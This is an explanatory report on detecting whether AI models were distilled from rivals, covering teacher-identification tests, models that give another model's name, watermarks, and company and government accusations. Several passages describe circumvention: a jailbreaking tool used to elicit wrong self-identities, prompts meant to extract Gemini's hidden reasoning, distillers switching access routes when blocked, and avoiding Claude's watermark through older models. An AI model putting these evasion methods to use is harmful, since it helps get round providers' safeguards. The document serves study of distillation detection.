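Without R1's reasoning, the test did not pick R1 for any student. On one collection of questions, R1 wrote about 5,100 words per question with its reasoning and 284 without it, so leaving out the reasoning removed most of the evidence. R1 also did worse than a randomly chosen candidate would have. A likely reason is that the students had learned to reason at length before answering, which made an answer without reasoning less probable than it had been before distillation.

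The test is limited for teachers such as o1, whose interface returns only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI could run the test on o1's full reasoning, but a rival who never saw that reasoning couldn't have trained on it.

### A threshold that did not travel

Rawat and colleagues also tested whether any candidate had taught the student, again using the margin between the two highest scores. On students they had trained themselves, a threshold of 0.067 gave the right answer in 85.5 percent of trials. They then ran 28 trials on the released students, half with R1 on the list and half without it. The same threshold was right in 15 of them, or 53.6 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

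Most of the errors were probably false alarms. When the researchers reset the threshold using released students, it rose to 0.176 in the only case for which they give a figure. Margins between two wrong candidates were apparently much larger for released models than for laboratory ones, so a low threshold produces false alarms.

The full test requires both collections of questions to point clearly to the same teacher. The researchers set its threshold on six of the seven released students, tested the remaining one, and repeated this for each student. The test flagged six of the seven and never identified a wrong teacher when R1 was missing. It missed s1.1-32B, which passed easily on one collection but had a margin of only 0.105 on the other.

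The test made no false detections in seven trials, but the true false-detection rate could still be as high as 35 percent. One wrong candidate came fairly close to being detected, with a p-value of 0.078 against a limit of 0.05. Every student was distilled from R1, so the reset threshold may not suit students of other teachers.

### Three disputed cases

Rawat and colleagues then turned to three releases whose teachers, if they had any, nobody outside the companies can confirm.

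| Suspect | Reference model | Candidates ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |

QwQ-32B is the clearest case. Its reference is a preview of the same model, and R1 led by a wide margin on both collections. Alibaba also had time to train on R1's answers, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after Alibaba's November 2024 preview and before QwQ-32B came out in March. But the researchers had to leave the preview off the list of candidates, and no other candidate writes reasoning as long as R1's. If Alibaba had only taught its model to reason at greater length, that might also have moved it closer to R1 than to the other candidates.

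The reference for DeepSeek-R1 is a much smaller and older model that has not learned to follow instructions. In the laboratory, tests using that kind of reference never identified gpt-oss-120b when it was the teacher.

No suitable reference was available for gpt-oss. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and Rawat and colleagues included it mainly to show how the method behaves without a good reference. They suggest that the ranking may arise because R1 and QwQ learned something from OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI could also have used to train gpt-oss. R1 would then resemble gpt-oss without having been its teacher. The low rank of o1 does not count against this explanation, because the test could not use o1's hidden reasoning.

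The paper calls these results a "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions". It validated the method only on students distilled from one teacher in the last stage of training, but the disputed models may have had several teachers at several stages.

### Unusual characters from o1 and o3

Rawat and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss through their test for the unusual characters of o1 and o3, such as the round bullet "•". The score is the suspect's gain on o1's original answers minus its gain on a copy of those answers in which codes replace the unusual characters.

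| Model | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1's output | Their starting models | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.037 |
| Gemma-3-27B, two versions | Gemma-2-27B, matching versions | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-1.1-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.073 |
| Five other Llama and Gemma models | Older relatives | −0.008 to 0.002 |
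| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-2 XL | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-2 XL | 0.51 |

The nine Llama and Gemma models served as controls. Three of them, all Gemma 3 models, tested significantly positive, but each of the four students scored at least 50 percent higher than any control.

The score between two generations of Gemma was −0.073, so something unrelated to o1 lowered the score as much as distillation from o1 raised it. Nine controls are too few to rule out an equally large increase in some other model family.

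R1 and gpt-oss score about ten times as high as the confirmed students, but their references are also far weaker, so the gap is weaker evidence of distillation than its size suggests. If an old model handles unusual characters badly, its successor can improve on them a lot, whatever it was trained on. The score also depends on the suspect's size, as gpt-oss-120b scores 0.32 higher than gpt-oss-20b from the same release. Rawat and colleagues treat the signal as a cue that needs supporting evidence.

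### Scoring how distilled a model is

In early 2025, shortly after R1 appeared, Lee, Zhou and colleagues tried to measure distillation in well-known models using only text (*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*). For one of their two scores, a language model rates how similar the suspect's answers are to GPT-4o's in content, logic and style, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 3.63, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17. An older version of GPT-4o scored 4.24.

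The method has no threshold above which a score suggests distillation. Microsoft's Phi-4, which the paper describes as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, scored 4.05, below Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3. The method also works poorly on the R1 students that the reference-based test identified easily. On maths questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 3.78 for similarity to R1, its actual teacher, and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview, higher than the finished o1's 4.50. Two good solutions to the same problem are bound to look alike, and without a baseline the score can't distinguish that similarity from the effect of distillation.

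To validate the similarity score, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model and then tested it on the same data. The model's score rose with each pass through the data, from 3.55 to 4.22 on one set of questions. This confirms that the score responds to direct imitation, but a real auditor would seldom have the student's training questions.

The other score counts answers in which a model gives the wrong name or maker for itself. To elicit them, the researchers used a jailbreaking tool, software that keeps rewriting a prompt until a model departs from its trained behaviour. Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-V3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus gave the most such answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

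Much of the effect came from leading prompts. DeepSeek-V3 contradicted its identity in 34 percent of attempts and explicitly claimed to be another known model in 25 percent. When Lee and colleagues counted only prompts without identity-related words, the figure fell to 7 percent. They acknowledge that some prompts involved role-play or strong hints.

The paper concludes that base models are more distilled than finished assistants, but its figures suggest that the assistants may simply have learned their own names. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B claimed to be another model in 21 percent of attempts, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 0.1 percent. Alibaba made the second by training the first further, which can teach a model its own name but doesn't undo earlier distillation. Phi-4's results also fit this explanation. It mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, and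 so received a modest score even though it is known to have been trained partly on GPT's output.

### Models that give another model's name

Users can see such slips without a jailbreaking tool. Li, Zhuang and colleagues collected several cases in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024). Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, said OpenAI had made it, and Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, answered that it was Baidu's Wenxin. Of the 27 models they tested, seven were confused about their identity. The researchers compared the models' outputs, found them clearly different and attributed the confusion to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. Different outputs are good evidence that one model is not a renamed copy of another, but they don't rule out training on the other model's text, because a student can write quite differently from its teacher.

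A later survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, posted on the forum LessWrong, tested 102 models and found that 38 gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77 percent of its answers and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in 39 percent. A larger follow-up, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, tested 190 models in eight languages with short questions such as "Who are you?" and no system prompt that might supply a name. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once.

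The 60 percent figure can make wrong names seem more common than they were. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1 percent of its answers. Each model answered 320 times, so even one that gives a wrong name in only 0.3 percent of its answers would more likely than not do so at least once.

Which wrong names a model gives is more informative than how often it gives them. Perceptron Mk1 was wrong in 88 percent of its answers, but its wrong answers included more than a dozen names, which suggests that it had learned no identity. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 were wrong, they named Claude 95 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Claude, and these errors are consistent with that accusation.

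Distillation can lead a student to identify as another model even when the training data names no model. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports an experiment in which open models learned from answers to 1,000 everyday questions by teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The training data excluded every answer that mentioned a model or a laboratory. The students often began to identify as GPT or Claude, apparently because they had learned to write like them.

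### Why a wrong name is weak evidence

The same experiment also weakens the case against a suspect. If a Claude-like style is enough to make a model call itself Claude, the model could have picked up both the style and the name from text that other people posted online. The name a model gives comes from its training text and instructions, not from inspecting its own weights. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that without a system prompt, even the newest Claude and OpenAI models can identify their family but not the specific model.

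For some time after ChatGPT appeared, nearly every description of an AI assistant on the web was of ChatGPT, so almost any new assistant would call itself ChatGPT. Models that misidentify themselves still mostly name a few well-known companies. In *STEMMA* (2026), a study that pressed models about their identity, most of the false answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Whether a model gives the wrong name can also depend on the language. In the survey of 190 models, Claude Opus 4.8 did so only in Chinese. One Claude model introduced itself as Alibaba's Qwen, and another answer, in Russian, gave the name DeepSeek-V3. An argument that Kimi's slips prove Moonshot distilled Claude would need to explain why these answers don't prove that Anthropic distilled Qwen and DeepSeek.

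A slip can also disappear within days. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten answers on July 17, 2026, but in none of 40 answers from the same service three days later. The experimenters suspect that Moonshot had fixed it. A careful developer can also replace the teacher's name in the data before training the student, so the absence of slips does not rule out distillation.

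The same experiments also tested whether Kimi K3 shares Claude's habits, beyond using its name. In a set of scenarios that tempted models to lie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88 percent of its answers, while Kimi K3 used them in 11 percent. When told that it was Claude, Kimi K3 agreed only half the time and hardly changed its style. The post also describes a separate study by Ryan Greenblatt, whose result is harder to dismiss. When the experimenter wrote the beginning of the answer, Kimi K3 completed it with dated technical identifiers for Claude models, which Claude itself never gives. But most of these identifiers appeared in response to a single phrasing of the question.

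### How an innocent model comes to look guilty

A model can be trained on the teacher's text even if its developer never queried the teacher. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the web contains text written or edited by AI, using more than five million pages and correcting for the errors of AI detectors. The share was near zero before 2022 and about 24 percent in August 2026. Since January 2025 it has risen by about eight percentage points a year. Developers who train on recent web pages therefore train on text from many earlier models, and few of those pages are labeled with the model used.

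Scattered web text is unlikely to trigger a watermark test. In *Watermark Basins*, the gradient test did no better than chance when at most a tenth of the training solutions carried the mark. The risk of a misleading positive is greater for tests of natural style, which have no secret key to distinguish one teacher's writing from AI text in general. The risk is also greater when a developer downloads a whole dataset that someone else compiled from the teacher's answers.

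Such datasets can have long histories. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a system that uses technical reports, dataset descriptions and code to trace the models and datasets behind a release. It found 1,060 dependencies for four well-documented releases, in chains of up to eight steps. It traced the fine-tuning data of one model, DR Tulu, to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through a dataset called ScholarQA. The developers themselves did not know about some of the dependencies. Not all of them would leave a trace in a model's writing, since some of the upstream models only filtered data or extracted text from scanned pages. But the system could count only what developers had published, so the true number is probably higher.

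Two models with a common ancestor can look like teacher and student. If models A and B were both trained on answers from o1, each may predict the other's text unusually well. A test that lacks o1's full reasoning, or leaves o1 off the list of candidate teachers, may then identify A as B's teacher. Release dates can rule out one direction of distillation, but they can't show that both models learned from o1.

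A student with several teachers poses a different problem. X-Coder, a released programming model, was trained on questions written by OpenAI's o3-mini and answers from several reasoning models, including R1 and a large Qwen model, so it has no single "true teacher". Rawat and colleagues also leave open what result their test would give if one model wrote the training text and another rewrote it. The student might resemble the writer, the rewriter, a mixture of the two, or neither.

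A watermark avoids many of these confusions, but people other than its owner can imitate it. Any student that has learned the mark can produce more text that carries it, as Gu and colleagues' imitator of Llama 2-Chat did. Someone could also spread such text to discredit the mark or incriminate a competitor. A tiny p-value would not rule out either case, because the suspect would still have trained on text with the mark.

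### What a flag means among 1,000 models

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 released models, as in the earlier screening example, but 20 of them were distilled from the owner's model. The first two rows below use the pooled rates of the gradient test for watermarks with a window of one. The last row uses the pooled rates of DistillTrace, which does not require a watermark.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Students flagged | Other models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
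|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1% | 17 | 10 | 64% |
| 79% | 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| 33% | 1% | 7 | 10 | 40% |

The stricter threshold gives up about one student and spares nine innocent developers. With DistillTrace, most of the accusations would be false.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how many released models are students of a given teacher, and the rates come from laboratory students that were easier to test than a rival's model would be. The false-positive rates also don't account for models that were exposed to the teacher indirectly. Suppose 50 of the 980 other models had trained on a public dataset of the teacher's marked answers, and the test flagged one in ten of them. That would add five flags to the second row and lower the share of flags that are correct from 94 to about 73 percent. A stricter threshold would help less with these models than with the rest, because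 they do carry a trace of the teacher's marked answers.

A flag is more likely to be correct when the owner already has grounds for suspicion. If account records had put the probability that a particular developer distilled the teacher at 50 percent, a flag from the test in the first row would raise it to about 99 percent, provided that indirect exposure did not cause the flag.

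## What AI companies and governments have reported

Account records are the main evidence in the public accusations of 2026. Anthropic and Google studied who was querying their models, how the queries reached them, and what prompts were used. Neither company published a test of a suspect model's outputs. Account records can also provide a reason to suspect a model before it is tested, which makes a positive test result credible.

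### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Some of their prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces useful training text. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product roadmap, and when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the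 new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic inferred from these records who was behind the accounts and what they wanted. The attribution has more support, because several kinds of record agree and, in some cases, other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic inferred the purpose from the huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. It published no log extracts or account lists, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution. It may have good reasons, since such details could expose customers or help distillers avoid detection.

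Anthropic had an unusual chance to test a student in the MiniMax case because it found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could have recorded the traces it expected and then compared the new model with an older one, but it reported no such comparison.

Google had described a smaller case eleven days earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. One instruction told Gemini to think in the main language of the user's input. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It named no company and said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, so the case may show little more than an attempt.

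### Larger numbers and more detailed claims

In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered seven laboratories and gave counts for five.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent or proxy accounts |
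|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | more than 1,500 |

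The counts can't simply be added or ranked, because they cover different periods and Alibaba's June and September figures overlap. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, describes Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning text it had already extracted. Xiaomi used some to judge the quality of answers, and Moonshot used some to serve its own customers.

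The September report makes more specific claims about training than the February one. According to the report, Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to every request to make Claude write its reasoning between text tags, and Alibaba then turned the transcripts into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic does not explain how it established that the transcripts were used for fine-tuning. The evidence may have come from the laboratories' use of Claude as a programmer. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs. If a rival uses the teacher to write or run its training code, the teacher's logs can contain much more direct evidence of distillation than a count of prompts.

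Logs can also contain no trace of a distiller. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had reached Claude through intermediaries, so their requests may have contained nothing that linked them to SenseTime.

Not every customer of a proxy service is distilling a model. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set up such a service through a shell company to collect conversations, partly because the service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models. But a reseller might choose those models because customers in China can't easily get them elsewhere.

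### When the suspect forwards questions to the teacher

According to the September report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, and DeepSeek did the same with some requests from users of certain coding tools. Such forwarding could mislead every test that relies on a suspect's online service.

If a tester's questions took that route, Claude would be answering them. The answers could contain Claude's watermark, style and even its name, even if the suspect model had learned none of them. This could also explain why Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude for a few days in July, though nobody has shown that those answers came from Claude. Testing downloaded weights avoids the problem. If the weights aren't available, the tester could repeat the test over several weeks and through different routes.

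### The US agencies' advisory

In April, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

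The agencies' advisory lists access routes including cloud providers, services that hide user metadata, and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. Some distillers' software switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies also name the source models and the skills those models supplied, but they don't explain how they traced particular data into particular students.

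According to the advisory, DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the listed sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither can have helped train the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025. They could have contributed to later versions of V3, but only if DeepSeek collected data after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released publicly, so its presence alone doesn't indicate unauthorised access.

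The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. Scale is good evidence of effort and of how much the companies valued the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models.

The advisory recommends that US companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Google mentions defences that can make a student perform worse. The selective fingerprinting that Xu and colleagues proposed would fit with these defences. But the agencies also say that distillers run quality checks to detect countermeasures, and a strong fingerprint might fail them.

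### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little. None of the three laboratories named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (2026).

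China's Commerce Ministry responded that the US claims were groundless and had no legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to the country's own technological strength.

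The Commerce Ministry's accusers largely agree with its general points about distillation, since they also call the technique legitimate. Xinhua's report of the ministry's reply does not address the alleged false accounts, proxies or forwarded customer requests, which are the claims that account records could best confirm or refute.

Some US companies also worry about how broadly governments might define the offence. According to Caixin Global (2026), Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed it.

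### One factor among several

US and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. A Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), quotes a US official familiar with the talks who said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

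Public evidence can't establish how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. SCSP cites a combined benchmark index on which the gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. As SCSP notes, such scores don't separate a developer's own progress from gains due to distillation. Separating them cleanly would require training the same model with and without the teacher's answers, which only the developers could do.

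Reuters found more direct evidence of training on other models' outputs in over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

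These documents identify both teacher and student without any statistical test. They also show that some distillation happens openly, and researchers could use these openly distilled students to check their detection methods. They don't establish whether the secret campaigns took place, or what the latest commercial models learned from them.

### Joining the logs to the model

Access logs show who collected the teacher's answers, whatever the student's architecture. They don't show what happened to the answers afterwards, but testing a suspected student can provide evidence that it was trained on them. Such a test doesn't show who collected the answers.

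An owner could use separate watermark keys to link suspicious accounts to a rival's model. It would sort the accounts into groups and mark its answers to each group with a different random key. When the rival released a new model, the owner would send it prompts from the logs and rank each key against decoys. Suppose only one group's key stood out, and the owner had traced that group to the rival through payments and metadata. The new model would then be unlikely to have picked up the watermark from ordinary web text, because few other people would have received text marked with that key.

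Even this result would not prove who sent the requests, because the rival could have bought the transcripts from a reseller. Splitting the traffic between many keys would also weaken every trace, because each key would have less text.

Logs can also help when there is no watermark. If the suspect model's token probabilities are available, the teacher's owner can check whether the suspect assigns higher probability to answers sent to the suspicious accounts than to similar answers that the teacher generated but never sent to anyone. This would adapt dataset inference to distillation. Neither Anthropic nor Google describes combining logs with a test of the suspect model, with or without a watermark.

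Better filtering may make such tests harder. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards cut distillers' data by 90 to 99 percent, while blocking harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. A student that receives a tenth of the text is likely to learn less from the teacher, but it will probably also carry a weaker trace of it.

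### The watermark in Claude's text

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, one of the distortion-free schemes described earlier. Anthropic adopted it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which since August 2 has required providers serving the EU to mark AI-generated content. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit use by region.

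Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect of watermarking on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers, but it gives no figures. It also cites Google's test on live Gemini traffic, in which users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. 404 Media objects that the people who judged quality in such work did not care about writing. That criticism concerns style more than accuracy, and most distillers care more about accuracy.

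Anthropic announced the watermark as a way to show whether Claude probably helped write a text. Neither the announcement nor the help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, mentions distillation. The watermark is also absent from Anthropic's September list of defences against distillation. The experiments described earlier showed that students can inherit a SynthID mark, so Anthropic could in principle test for it, but it has announced no plan to.

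Such a test could not detect training on outputs generated before the watermark existed, and the campaigns in the September report took place mostly before then. Distillers also concentrated on code and tool use, and Anthropic says the mark is sparser in code and factual text, where fewer words are interchangeable. Anthropic describes the size of the window, which strongly affects detection, only as "a few words".

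The mark contains no information about the user, so finding it in a student would not identify the account that collected the text. Claude's ordinary customers also receive marked text, so the mark will spread across the web and into other developers' training data. A distiller may be able to avoid the mark by using one of six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic warns that text from these models may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes the temperature or similar settings.

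Outsiders would need Anthropic's cooperation to run a distillation test, because the test depends on the secret key. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, researchers, journalists and some other organisations, to check whether Claude processed a given text.

About 190 organisations, including several other large AI developers, have signed the EU code of practice on marking, but Anthropic doesn't say which of them mark text. Google already uses SynthID in Gemini. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* describes OpenAI's work as mainly on images and audio, though OpenAI's textGrain scheme does mark text. The same article gives December 2, 2026 as the deadline for older models to comply. If more developers marked their text, more of them would have a key to test with, but each could test only for its own watermark.

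### No test has visibly reached a court

None of these company reports, official statements or press accounts mentions a court case, sanction or regulatory decision that used a distillation test as evidence, though one may exist.

A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global that US companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law gives a clear, usable definition of distillation. AsiaOne also reported that distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. In the July talks, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to the US official.

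The evidence a claimant needs would depend on the complaint. Account records might be enough to show that a customer used a false identity or broke the terms of service. To win an order against a particular released model, the claimant would probably also have to show that the model was trained on the teacher's answers. Internal documents or testimony from the developer's staff could establish that directly. Without them, the claimant would need a test of the model itself, and the court would need to know how often that test flags models that were not trained on those answers.
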